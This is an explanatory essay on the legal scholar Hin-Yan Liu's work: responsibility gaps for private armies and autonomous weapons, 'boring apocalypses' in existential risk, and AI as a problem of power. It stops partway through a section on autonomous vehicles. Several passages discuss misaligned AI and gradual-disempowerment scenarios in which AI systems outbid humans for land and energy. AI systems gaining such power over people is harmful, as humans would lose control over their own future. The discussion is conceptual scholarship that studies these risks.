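# Hin-Yan Liu on responsibility, slow catastrophe, AI power and legal disruption

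## Responsibility for private armies and autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2019

Hin-Yan Liu, an associate professor of law at the University of Copenhagen, writes about artificial intelligence, risks to humanity's survival, and how legal systems fail to cope with both. He earned a psychology degree in Canada, then studied law in London, and finished a doctorate on private military companies at King's College London in 2012. He came to Copenhagen in 2015 after research posts in Florence. His main co-authors are Matthijs Maas, whose doctorate he supervised, and Kristian Cedervall Lauta, a Copenhagen scholar of disaster law.

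Liu's University of Copenhagen profile describes an agenda that uses new technologies "as a mirror upon the contemporary regulatory order". The idea is that a machine that fits no legal category exposes assumptions lawyers built into the categories without noticing, very often that a human makes the decision. According to a second university page, *Hin-Yan Liu*, he is motivated by a concern with structural biases that look like injustice but that nobody can express in legal terms. Almost all of his work is conceptual, with no experiments and little data, so the fair test is whether his distinctions sort hard cases better than existing legal distinctions do.

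The first hard cases about responsibility came from war. International humanitarian law, the treaties and customary rules that limit how armed forces fight, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions, and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain. These rules presuppose that someone is held responsible for a breach. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, and Robert Sparrow made it a central argument about weapons in 2007.

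Sparrow argues that it is unethical to use autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. He holds that fighting justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death. In his view, the programmers cannot be if they warned that the machine might choose badly, and the commander cannot be if the machine's choices were truly its own and nobody could predict them. Nor does it make sense to punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. The argument applies only to machines that, as Schieman describes them in a reply to Sparrow, can operate largely free of human control but have little capacity for moral understanding. The people using a simpler machine would be responsible for what it did, while a much more sophisticated machine might itself be responsible.

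### Impunity as a product of law

Liu came to the same problem by studying private military companies, which sell armed services to governments and other clients. Critics have long complained that nobody is held responsible for the harm these companies' staff do. Liu's doctoral thesis, which Hart published in 2015 as *Law's Impunity*, argues that ordinary legal processes are themselves a source of this impunity. That reverses the natural explanation, that there are too few rules or too little will to enforce them.

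A court decides whether a wrong that the law already defines took place, and whether this defendant committed it. Liu draws on the legal theorist Scott Veitch, who holds that a loss outside those definitions is not a legal injury, however grave it is. So a real harm can leave its victims with no case to bring. This can easily happen with private military companies. Lawyers disagree about their legal status, and a company stands between the client state and the person holding the gun, so each party can meet its own obligations while the victims get nothing.

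Liu's argument is persuasive as a warning about remedies. If the categories cause the harm, another rule written in the same categories may only move it elsewhere. The argument is harder to accept, without more evidence, as an explanation of why contractors escape punishment. Governments that hire armed companies have an obvious interest in not prosecuting them, which could explain the impunity without any theory of law. Evidence favouring Liu's explanation over this one would come from cases in which prosecutors were willing and the facts were clear, but the charge failed because no one fitted the definition of the offence.

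### Weapon or combatant

Liu's *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems* (2012), an article in the Red Cross's law journal, links his work on contractors to his work on autonomous weapons. Liu argues that contractors gained a reputation for impunity because lawyers had not settled how to classify them, and that military robots were heading the same way.

Humanitarian law distinguishes between people and things on a battlefield. If lawyers class an armed robot as a weapon, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to check before fielding it whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers then treat what the robot does as the act of whoever used it. Combatants, by contrast, have duties of their own, may surrender and accept surrender, and can stand trial.

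Liu argues that neither label, weapon or combatant, fits. Weapons from the arrow to the ballistic missile were inert tools that people used. An armed drone is a platform that carries weapons, and an autonomous one also influences or makes the decision to use them. Yet combatant status carries protections meant for human beings. The German military manual defines combatants as persons who take part in using a weapon or weapon system "in an indispensable function". Without the word "persons", the definition would also cover targeting software. Liu uses this example to show how much the distinction depends on one word, but he does not propose deleting it, because the consequences for the law of war would be profound.

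One practical problem is that lawyers review weapons piece by piece. Liu repeats the roboticist Noel Sharkey's account of the Predator drone, which US military lawyers first approved for surveillance. When the air force wanted to arm it with Hellfire missiles, the lawyers reasoned that the drone and the missile had each already passed review, so the combination didn't need one. Liu concedes that this may have been harmless for the Predator, because a human pilot still controlled it. But if software replaced the pilot, lawyers who reasoned the same way would approve a new way of fighting that no one had examined. Liu similarly argues that because the review covers a weapon's "normal or expected use", states should have reviewed drones again once they became the standard instrument of targeted killing, a legally disputed practice.

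The other problem is surrender, which is an institution between rival combatants. Iraqi soldiers surrendered to a remotely piloted American aircraft in the first Gulf War, and that worked because people were watching the video. Whether a more autonomous system would recognise an attempt to surrender is partly an engineering question. It is also a conceptual question, because nobody can surrender to a weapon such as a rifle. A machine that can accept surrender therefore seems to be more than a weapon, but one that cannot may kill people whom the law protects.

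Liu uses older cases to show that machines confuse targets. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, after its automated Aegis system had marked the airliner as an "assumed enemy". In 2003 Patriot batteries classified two allied aircraft as Iraqi rockets, and both were lost. The Vincennes crew authorised the launch, which is evidence against the view that requiring human approval solves the problem. Their role also makes the case poor evidence about full autonomy, which had hardly any examples to study in 2012.

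Liu ends the article by suggesting that remote and autonomous systems might share one new legal category, but his argument about decision-making supports a new category only for autonomous systems. He says early on that remote systems in the strict sense raise little that is new, because a human operator controls them fully. He has other worries about remote systems, such as hackers taking over a drone and leaving its controller's responsibility in doubt, but these give little reason to classify a drone as something other than a weapon.

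In the most durable part of the article, Liu responds to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had argued that machines could come to obey the law of war better than soldiers do because they feel no fear or rage and can hold fire at risk to themselves. Liu grants that Arkin may be right, but draws on the legal scholar Peter Cane's distinction between prospective responsibility, meaning duties that bind before the act, and historic responsibility, meaning accountability after it. Engineers can program the duties into a machine, but not the accountability. A force of robots might therefore commit fewer violations than soldiers do, with no one held accountable for any of them. Liu thinks that blaming the nearest human would not solve this problem, because the machine's own decision may break the causal chain to that person, who then becomes a scapegoat.

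### Two kinds of responsibility

Liu rebuilt this argument in "Refining responsibility", his chapter in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), which he co-edited with Bhuta, Beck and colleagues. He based it on the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's list of four meanings of "responsible". Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Causal responsibility links an event to whatever brought it about. Liability is exposure to legal sanction, and capacity is the ability to understand and follow rules.

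In Liu's later restatement of the chapter, the argument depends on the difference between role responsibility and causal responsibility. Role responsibility concerns omission, or failing to perform a duty, while causal responsibility, in the sense that matters after a killing, concerns commission, or carrying out the act. In ordinary life one person usually bears both, which is why lawyers treat them as one. A soldier who shoots a prisoner, for example, has both breached a duty and done the killing. An autonomous weapon system separates the two, because the humans around it keep their duties while the machine does the killing. On Liu's account, however much role responsibility those humans bear, it does not amount to causal responsibility.

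The chapter also separates functional autonomy from discretional autonomy. A drone that flies and navigates by itself has functional autonomy, which poses no great legal problem. The serious legal problems begin with discretional autonomy, when a weapon can decide whom to attack.

A hypothetical case illustrates the distinctions. An army sends an autonomous drone to patrol a road for six hours and attack rocket launchers. The manufacturer tested the drone properly, the state's lawyers reviewed it, and the commander checked the intelligence, which showed no civilian traffic. A convoy of lorries carrying displaced families and water tanks then turns onto the road. The software classifies the tanks as launch tubes, and the drone attacks the convoy, killing thirty people.

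If the commander knew about the families and sent the drone anyway, there is no responsibility gap, since the drone was the instrument of a crime. If the commander ignored a report of refugees on the road, a court-martial could punish that breach of duty. But the offence would be carelessness in planning, and the families might reasonably say that this does not describe what happened to them. In the case as described, though, everybody did their job. Role responsibility is satisfied at every level, while causal responsibility stops at a machine, which lacks the capacity for blame. Liu and Zawieska make the general point in *From responsible robotics towards a human rights regime* (2020) that robotics can be responsible and irresponsible at once, depending on which concept of responsibility is meant.

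One objection remains despite the chapter's distinctions. A human pilot who honestly made the same mistake as the drone would probably be guilty of nothing, because war crimes generally require a guilty mind. Thirty people would still be dead, with nobody to punish. On this view, the gap is no different from what has always followed accidents in war. Liu's best answer would be that an investigator can ask the pilot what they saw and believed, and a court can find the mistake unreasonable, whereas with the drone there is no one to question or judge. This difference is real but smaller than the phrase "responsibility gap" suggests, and good logging of what the software registered would make it smaller still.

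### From the single weapon to the network

By 2019 Liu thought the debate over autonomous weapons had stalled. In *From the autonomy framework towards networks and systems approach*, an article in a special journal issue called "Beyond Killer Robots", he blames the fixation with autonomy. He argues that lawyers who define the technology by its autonomy keep returning to the same questions about control and liability, and can find no more answers in existing doctrine. He proposes two other ways to frame the technology, as networks and as systems.

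Liu had introduced the idea in 2012. Lawyers look for one definite entity to hold responsible for one definite effect, but Liu quoted the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who argued that in a network or swarm, agency is spread out and no single part controls the action. In the convoy example, a satellite feed might have flagged the road, a database scored the lorries as suspicious, a second drone confirmed the score, and a software update the night before shifted the threshold for attack. Whether the first drone was autonomous then seems irrelevant.

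Liu separates legal problems, which lawyers know how to frame, from legal mysteries, which they have no ready response to. He argues that autonomy raises legal problems and is the easier part, while networks and systems seem to touch on mysteries. He believes that taking all of them seriously leads to converging arguments for a moratorium on deploying autonomous weapon systems.

Liu's diagnosis is stronger than the proposed remedy, a moratorium on autonomous weapons. Armed forces were networks long before they had software, and a human pilot acting on the same feed, database and score would be nearly as hard to single out as responsible. If the problem is distributed agency, a moratorium leaves most of it in place. To justify the moratorium, Liu also needs to claim that removing the last human decision makes a distributed process much worse, which is the autonomy argument again.

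### Can existing law close the gap?

Many lawyers and philosophers think that Liu and Sparrow have looked for responsibility too narrowly. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the US defence studies centre DKI APCSS, argues that AI has not changed the moral structure of warfare. It says that artillery, strategic bombing and precision missiles each put more distance between those who use force and those who suffer it, and that AI continues this trend. This contradicts Liu's 2012 claim that autonomy marks a break with every earlier weapon. I think Liu's position is slightly stronger, because delegating the use of force to a machine is different from using force at a greater distance.

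 A gunner twenty kilometres away still chooses where the shell goes.

Other writers accept that something has changed and look for a different party to hold responsible. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2022) treats it as undisputed that humans must retain responsibility, and examines both the criminal responsibility of individuals and the responsibility of states under the law.

State responsibility is the most promising route. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and this doesn't require proof of a guilty mind. The international lawyer Bérénice Boutin notes that scholars have explored this route relatively little for military AI. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) looks for a precedent in landmines, which also explode without anyone choosing the victim, and in the claims commission that dealt with them after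 the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. Liu set mines aside in 2012 because they don't make decisions. That hardly matters for a claim against a state, which depends on whose weapon it was and which rule its use broke.

The second half of that question is the problem, because much of the law on attacks consists of duties of care, such as taking feasible precautions. If the army in the convoy case took every feasible precaution, its government may argue that it broke no rule and owes nothing. State responsibility closes the gap reliably only if states also accept a stricter rule, under which whoever fields an autonomous weapon is liable for its mistakes.

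Command responsibility helps less, because in its usual legal form it punishes commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, and a drone does not commit crimes. Schieman nevertheless argues that command responsibility and shared responsibility are enough, because war is a collective activity and machines kill on behalf of many people. On this view, we should be frightened by how many of us might deserve blame. HCSS's *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), a policy note from a Hague research centre, also approaches these weapons through collective responsibility. This approach directly addresses the network problem because it does not require a single culprit. Liu's worry about scapegoats still applies when collective blame turns into individual punishment, because a technician's small share in a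 shared wrong cannot justify a prison sentence for thirty deaths.

So Liu is right that these replies mostly supply duties and payments rather than a person who did the killing. Whether that defeats them depends on what responsibility is for. Strict state liability and demanding duties on commanders could achieve nearly everything needed to compensate victims and make armies careful, but none of the replies is enough if victims are owed a culprit. Liu's later work leans towards the first aim. Liu and Zawieska propose human rights that people could assert directly against harms from robots and AI, an approach that starts from the person harmed and leaves the search for a wrongdoer until later.

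### The international talks

States would have to agree to any stricter rule or moratorium. The main forum has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty framework for restricting particular arms. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reports that 55 states backed a joint statement there that year. They wanted to prohibit some autonomous weapons, regulate others, and preserve "a framework of human responsibility and accountability".

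Fifty-five states were not enough because the forum works by consensus. Bode et al. (2023) judged that the talks had stalled, with China, Russia and the United States taking different approaches. They warned that without global rules, states already using such weapons would set the norms through their practice. Liu had already argued in 2012 that states seldom restrict weapons that promise them military superiority, and that a lack of regulation becomes harder to correct once the weapons have spread.

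## Boring apocalypses and existential risk without one great disaster, 2016 to 2020

Liu's work on weapons dealt with harm that nobody had clearly caused. At a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk in 2016, Liu, Lauta and Maas considered whether humanity could end in a similar way, through many ordinary failures rather than one great disaster. Their paper appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2018 and was reprinted in *An Anthology of Global Risk* in 2024.

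Liu, Lauta and Maas's *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018) starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Such a risk is extreme in scope, because it affects all future generations, and in intensity, because it devastates everyone it affects. A global catastrophic risk, such as a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people, can do terrible damage worldwide without being existential, because humanity recovers.

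"Governing Boring Apocalypses" largely accepts Bostrom's account of the outcome but objects that researchers had studied too few of the routes to it. According to the paper, they looked for single events, such as a nuclear war or the arrival of a superintelligent machine, that would bring about the end directly and fairly quickly. The paper calls such an event an existential hazard and argues that it is sufficient for the outcome but not necessary. A large enough asteroid would destroy humanity however well governments worked, but humanity could also reach the same end without one if enough smaller things went wrong together.

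This disagreement with Bostrom is mainly about which risks researchers had been studying, and much less about what the concept of existential risk covers. The authors acknowledge in a note that Bostrom's own list of existential outcomes includes permanent stagnation and later ruin, neither of which has to come from a single disaster.

The word "boring" is somewhat ambiguous. "Governing Boring Apocalypses" draws on two writers who disagree about collapse. Jared Diamond wrote that collapse could be slow and drawn out, whereas the historian Niall Ferguson argued that a civilisation can look stable for a long time until a slight disturbance tips it over. The kind of collapse Ferguson described is boring only in its cause. The difference matters for policy because governments have time to notice a slow decline but not a sudden one.

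### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The paper's central formula comes from disaster studies, which is Lauta's field:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger. A vulnerability is a weakness within human systems that makes them more likely to fail under pressure, and exposure is where the hazard can reach that weakness. Liu and colleagues write that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". An earthquake, for example, threatens a city only if the city lies in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions could fail in a quake of that size.

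In the cases that researchers had mostly studied, the hazard is the existential part. For a few hazards the other two terms hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that makes the region of space around Earth unlivable. The authors then move the word "existential" to the other terms:

Existential risk = hazard × existential vulnerability × exposure

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × existential exposure

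In these versions the hazard can be minor, or even a series of events that nobody notices. But the authors hold that even a very fragile system needs some hazard to set off its failure.

In an invented example, a rare hazard that would kill everyone whatever they did has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. A minor shock, such as the failure of a regional power grid, has a yearly chance of 1 in 10. This shock has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching a system on which the whole world depends (exposure), and the damage then has a 1 in 50 chance of spreading to irreversible collapse (vulnerability). The yearly chance of collapse by this slow route is 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50, which is also 1 in 10,000.

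Halving the vulnerability, by adding spare capacity or breaking up systems that fail together, would not reduce the risk from the rare hazard, which kills everyone anyway. But it would cut the chance of the slow route to 1 in 20,000 and the total risk by a quarter. A government that looked only at the rare hazard would miss this improvement.

But halving the number of shocks or halving exposure would reduce the risk from the slow route by exactly as much as halving vulnerability, so the arithmetic does not show that vulnerability should come first. The argument for working on vulnerability has to be that it is cheaper or more feasible, perhaps because there are endless possible shocks but only a few systems that everyone depends on.

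The authors use the formula to express how the three variables are related, not for calculation. They describe it in a note as "not a mathematically valid equation" and give no estimates. That is sensible, since the variables affect one another. A blackout can weaken the institutions that have to deal with the next one, and multiplying three fixed numbers leaves out this effect.

### Omission, negligence and intention

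The paper's most distinctively legal idea is to sort vulnerabilities by how people let them arise. Ontological vulnerabilities come with existing as humans in this universe. Passive ones come from failing to act, active ones from acting without enough care, and intentional ones from deciding to keep a weakness because it serves a purpose. The paper matches the last three to the legal concepts of omission, negligence and intention. It also divides the passive and active classes into built, institutional and cultural weaknesses, which roughly means weaknesses in infrastructure, top-down organisation and social habits.

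| Vulnerability | Legal counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | None | Human bodies need food, water and air almost without interruption |
| Passive, built | Omission | There is no asteroid defence |
| Passive, institutional | Omission | The world lacks an effective body for managing global crises |
| Passive, cultural | Omission | The public dismisses disaster scenarios as science fiction |
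| Active, built | Negligence | Computer chips in use everywhere share the same security flaws |
| Active, institutional | Negligence | Bureaucratic incentives block action on known risks |
| Active, cultural | Negligence | Distrust of the authorities hampers disaster response |
| Intentional | Intention | Nuclear forces stand ready to launch on a warning that may be false |

A parallel classification covers exposure. Ontological exposure includes living on a planet that asteroids can hit. Indirect and direct exposure arise from social arrangements that have some other purpose. Both can affect either society or the natural environment it depends on, and deforestation, for example, is a direct exposure of nature. Intentional exposure includes keeping nuclear weapons for deterrence.

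Liu and colleagues also use New Orleans as a small-scale case. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions on rebuilding a city that it knew would remain unsafe, and encouraged residents to return. Liu and colleagues do not blame the residents, since people often have good reasons of culture, history or livelihood for staying in dangerous places. They also think that governments at every level make similar choices.

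The intentional class is probably the most useful, because it identifies weaknesses that better engineering will not remove. A state may accept some chance of accidental nuclear war because it thinks a perfectly safe deterrent would frighten nobody. To reduce the danger, someone has to change the state's mind about deterrence or offer it another kind of security. Liu and his co-authors say law and policy become more relevant as one moves from ontological towards intentional vulnerabilities. That is true in the sense that a government could reverse its own decision, but these may also be the vulnerabilities that governments are least willing to remove.

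The legal labels have a problem that Liu's earlier work should have made obvious. An omission is usually a legal wrong only if somebody had a duty to act, and negligence requires a duty of care. No court recognises a general duty to protect humanity from asteroids, so it is unclear who committed the omission. The labels describe well enough how weaknesses arise, but they do not identify a responsible party, and the responsibility gap may be wider for a whole civilisation than for any weapon.

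### AI risk before superintelligence

When the authors wrote, researchers studying existential risk from AI concentrated on superintelligence, and above all on whether its goals would match human interests. The authors think this work is necessary, but they argue that much weaker systems could also contribute to an existential outcome. Liu placed this kind of threat at the third level of AI's power in another 2018 article.

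Their main example is AI surveillance, which could reduce one existential risk while adding to two others. Automatic hacking, sensors and data analysis might help governments catch someone engineering a pandemic. A totalitarian regime could use the same tools to find and repress its opponents. If the tools made hidden nuclear weapons easier to locate, they could also upset deterrence, because a state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more reason to use them early.

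A second, less direct route begins with cyberattacks, computer-generated propaganda and unemployment from automation. These would not end civilisation, but they might make people so anxious about technology and so distrustful of regulators that governments rush into bad laws and stop cooperating. Humanity would then be worse at handling engineered diseases and climate change as well as AI. This chain of events is plausible, but the paper gives no evidence on how likely any step is.

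The authors also warn against merely "symbolic" safety. They fear that politicians will announce a simple technical fix, such as more vaccine production or subsidies for AI safety research, and use it as an excuse to do nothing more. Work on direct hazards could then leave humanity more fragile overall.

In the earlier example, removing the rare fatal hazard cuts the total risk from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Complacency would cancel that gain only if it doubled the risk from the slow route, for instance by raising vulnerability from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25. That could happen, but the paper describes no case in which success against a hazard had such an effect. The weaker claim, that success against one hazard can hide the risk that remains, is much easier to accept.

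They propose adaptation, which here means making society more robust before disaster strikes. Robustness makes sense against a slow catastrophe, though it would seem pointless against one that killed everyone regardless, and governments can pursue it alongside efforts to prevent particular hazards. One of the paper's examples of fragility is the world's dependence on a few staple crops, which leaves it vulnerable to a single engineered disease. Growing a wider range of crops would help against that disease and many lesser ones, so it would be worth the money even if no apocalypse was coming.

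Liu and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to reduce a risk can create new vulnerabilities. They list geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, as a possible source because even a temporary interruption could be disastrous. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp extend this worry to the whole field, warning that existential risk researchers could recommend responses that do net harm. They also think the field has drifted from best practice in disaster risk reduction, which supports Liu and colleagues' decision to borrow from that discipline.

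### Problems with the categories

AI is hard to place in the scheme. The paper lists "misaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, as an intentional vulnerability. It also lists AI as an indirect exposure, and elsewhere includes it among the technologies that pose existential hazards. These entries may be consistent if AI plays different parts in different scenarios, but then the tables classify those parts, and a reader needs to know the scenario before the tables are useful. The intentional label is also odd, because hardly anyone sets out to build a misaligned AI. Under the paper's definitions, a company that built one by accident would seem to belong under negligence.

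The line between passive and active vulnerability is also thin, as Liu and his co-authors concede for institutions. They suggest that failing to coordinate on a known danger, such as climate change, is active, while failing to fund research into unknown dangers is passive. Yet their table lists the lack of global coordination on existential risks as a passive vulnerability, although many of those risks are known. The distinction matters to lawyers because liability may depend on it, but it often makes no difference to someone deciding what to repair.

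A more serious problem is that "Governing Boring Apocalypses" blurs the line between hazard and vulnerability. It treats vaccine production as a typical narrow fix aimed at the danger itself. But vaccines reduce vulnerability, since they make people less likely to fall ill and do not stop a new virus from appearing. Similarly, the paper counts the lack of an asteroid defence as a passive vulnerability, even though asteroid defence is among the field's standard proposals for dealing with a hazard. If every missing defence is a vulnerability, existential risk researchers had been working on vulnerabilities all along. They had neglected only a smaller set of institutional and cultural weaknesses, and the paper's criticism is strongest when it sticks to those.

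### Would a collapse be permanent?

Bostrom's definition requires extinction or a permanent loss of potential, and a collapse need not involve either. The 1-in-50 figure in the example combines two steps. It might consist of a 1-in-5 chance that the damage spreads into a global collapse and a 1-in-10 chance that humanity never recovers. If the chance of never recovering were 1 in 100 instead, the slow route would have a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, ten times lower. The argument is therefore very sensitive to the chance of never recovering, which the authors do not discuss.

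The historical cases do little to support Liu and his co-authors, because people survived the collapses of past civilisations and built new ones. Their best response is that those civilisations were fairly isolated from each other, whereas today's have merged, so there might be no prosperous society outside the collapse to help with rebuilding. This is a reason to expect a worse collapse and perhaps a slower recovery, but it falls well short of showing that recovery would never happen.

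A 2022 article in the *Intergenerational Justice Review* proposes separating extinction more clearly from other existential risks, and uses nuclear war to examine how resilient humanity is. The separation is useful for boring apocalypses because showing that everyone would die requires very different evidence from showing that survivors could not rebuild. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, report that the definition of existential risk is still debated, and that accounts of it now cover cascades towards unrecoverable collapse as well as direct events.

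### The Covid-19 pandemic

In *Apocalypse Now?* (2020), Liu, Lauta and Maas drew lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic. They examined why international law and institutions had fallen short, tested and refined their model of hazard, vulnerability and exposure against a real disaster, and considered where the study and governance of existential risk might go next.

Covid-19 fits the view that weaknesses can matter as much as the hazard. *Lessons from COVID-19*, from CSER, the Cambridge centre that held the 2016 conference, points out that the World Bank and the British government had foreseen a pandemic. Training exercises in various countries had revealed large gaps in preparation, but governments often did nothing about them. In the terms of the 2018 paper, these gaps were institutional vulnerabilities.

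New Zealand's experience illustrates the role of exposure. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, recount that the country had planned narrowly for influenza. Its decision-makers had not considered closing the border or running managed quarantine, which turned out to be the most effective measures. Both measures kept people away from the virus without changing the virus or making people less susceptible to it. Boyd and Wilson also cite the Covid-19 article on the mental habits that lead analysts to miss risks, such as failing to grasp exponential growth.

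However, the pandemic was an easy test of the theory. Almost any disaster can be divided into hazard, vulnerability and exposure once it has happened, so a good fit proves little. A harder test would be to name the weakest systems in advance and see whether they were the ones that failed. Covid-19 also provides no evidence about the theory's most doubtful step, from a global disaster to an irreversible one, because the world did not collapse.

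The paper's influence is hard to measure. The anthology's introduction to it describes the approach as "now widely adopted", but the University of Copenhagen's record of the article lists only sixteen citations in the Scopus database. A 2023 report from the United Nations disaster risk office uses a similar scheme. According to *What could go wrong?*, a post on the blog Existential Crunch, the office looked for hazards that could escalate into global catastrophe when they combine with vulnerabilities and exposures. Disaster researchers were using these terms long before 2018, so the office may not have taken them from Liu and colleagues. Liu later applied the concepts of hazard and vulnerability to law itself.

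### Gradual risks from AI

Interest in slow routes to catastrophe grew once AI became the main subject of existential risk research. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive hypothesis, in which one abrupt event ends or cripples humanity, with an accumulative one. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, wear down economies, politics and public trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

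This is very close to the 2018 argument about unspectacular AI trends, but Kasirzadeh puts more weight on change over time. Suppose that in the earlier example such harms raised the 1-in-50 vulnerability by 5 per cent every year. Although no single year would look much worse than the one before, after fifty years the vulnerability would be above 1 in 5, and the slow route's yearly chance would have risen from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 870.

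Kasirzadeh's main opponent is the philosopher Toby Ord, who understands an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event", not a combination of events that is bad in sum. The two views may be easier to reconcile than they seem, because even a gradual decline has a last moment at which recovery is possible. One could call that moment decisive, though the practical worry is that nobody would recognise it at the time.

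Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a different process, in which nothing has to collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human work and thought. A government funded by taxes on its citizens has a reason to keep them productive and represented. If it came to depend mainly on taxes on AI profits, it would lose much of that reason. Companies and governments that kept people in charge would also lose out to competitors that did not, so good intentions might not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

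In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their say over what the economy is for. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of influence existential in either case.

The 2018 formula does not fit this process well. Liu and colleagues require an external hazard to set off a failure, whereas here institutions follow their ordinary incentives and may look successful throughout. The closest match in the 2018 paper is a one-line table entry, under direct exposure, for economic and political processes that pursue a legitimate goal in increasingly perverse ways. *Gradual Disempowerment* develops that idea into a full mechanism.

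It also better explains why humanity might not recover. Past regimes, however cruel, depended on people and tended to fall if they could not support their people. People who had lost their economic and political leverage to machines would have little means of winning it back. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* lacks this kind of argument for permanence, though the argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly every important role.

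Liu, Lauta and Maas argued in 2018 that AI could contribute to an existential outcome without a superintelligence and through harms that look minor one at a time. Kasirzadeh and, separately, Kulveit and colleagues put forward similar ideas years later. Both contrast their central idea with sudden AI takeover, and neither introduces it as a development of the 2018 paper. The resemblance alone is not evidence that the earlier paper influenced them.

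*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that both newer scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human societies lose control. This assumption is a problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario in particular, because an economy that is breaking down may be unable to keep building chips, data centres and power stations. AI progress might then stall before the damage became irreversible. The objection applies less to the 2018 argument, because a boring apocalypse can begin with failing crops or power grids and does not need AI to keep improving.

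## AI as a problem of power, from 2017

People who slowly lose their say over society are losing power, and Liu had already written about AI in those terms. *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published in the same year as "Governing Boring Apocalypses", argues that efforts to regulate AI may be too specific, or may miss the point, because the core problems are problems of power. The article borrows part of its structure from the political theorist Steven Lukes, who set out a theory of power in a 1974 book.

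### Lukes's three dimensions

Political scientists used to measure power by watching open disagreements and recording who won. If a city council votes on a limit for factory smoke and the local steel company gets it defeated, the company has shown power over the council. Lukes accepts this as the first dimension of power but thinks it misses a great deal. The second dimension is control of the agenda. If the company keeps smoke off the council's agenda, there is no vote to record. The third is the shaping of desires. Residents who think of smoke as a sign of good wages won't complain about it, so there may be no visible conflict.

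Lukes used a real case much like this one, from the political scientist Matthew Crenson's comparison of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel dominated, did not until 1962. Crenson thought the company's reputation had kept the subject quiet for years with little effort from the company.

The shaping of desires is the most contested part of the theory, because an observer has to know what people would have wanted if nobody had influenced them. Lukes appealed to people's real interests. Critics reply that this lets a theorist overrule what people say they want. The same difficulty arises whenever someone accuses an AI system of manipulation.

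### Liu's double challenge

Liu argues that AI creates a new kind of power relationship and also weakens the procedures and institutions that people would normally use to resist it. The new relationship has three levels. AI gains power over individuals and groups by displacing everyday decisions. It gains power over the direction of society, including its rights, values and aspirations, and some of these changes are hard to reverse. Finally, it may gain power that threatens humanity's existence.

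Liu says that these levels map only roughly onto Lukes's dimensions. Power over everyday decisions resembles winning an open dispute, since both concern particular decisions, but when a program filters out a job application, the applicant may never learn that there was anything to dispute. Power over society's direction overlaps with both agenda control and the shaping of desires, because it affects which futures stay open and what people come to value. Power over humanity's existence has no counterpart, because Lukes was explaining how some people get others to comply, which is possible only while those others exist.

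The two schemes don't match because Lukes sorts power by how it works and Liu sorts it by how much is at stake. For example, a government that kept an existential risk off the agenda would be using one of Lukes's less visible kinds of power over the most serious of Liu's subjects. Liu's levels are therefore more useful for listing what AI might affect than for explaining how.

The other half of the challenge is that AI tends to make people feel inferior and erodes their means of checking power. Liu adds that existing institutions have weaknesses that went unnoticed because nothing had tested them this way. Feelings of inferiority and weak checks could reinforce each other, since a judge who believes that software predicts reoffending better than any person has less reason to overrule it. But feeling inferior does not always lead to deference. Chess players have known for decades that computers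 play better, yet chess computers have no power over people.

Liu used Scott Veitch's account of unrecognised harms in his work on private armies, and Veitch has since reached a similar view about institutions. Veitch (2025) argues that developing AI depends on economic and legal power, but that even the most rigorous legal and political regimes are increasingly unable to restrain the resulting technology.

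### One rule for every car

Autonomous vehicles are Liu's most detailed example of how such power could arise without anyone seeking it. He first presented the argument at a conference in Aarhus in 2016 and expanded it in a 2017 article. In *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu (2018) distinguished three ways a transport system could repeatedly disadvantage the same people, whether or not anyone intended it.

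Some crashes will remain unavoidable, and a car's software will then influence who gets hurt. Writers on the subject often use the trolley problem, in which a bystander must decide whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills fewer people. The bystander has nothing to gain, but a car's manufacturer wants to please its customer and the customer wants to live, so either of them would look for the collision that is safest for the passenger. This bias towards passengers is Liu's first type of structural discrimination. Following the philosopher Patrick Lin, Liu notes that a car protecting its passenger might aim for the lightest object, which would put children at greater risk.

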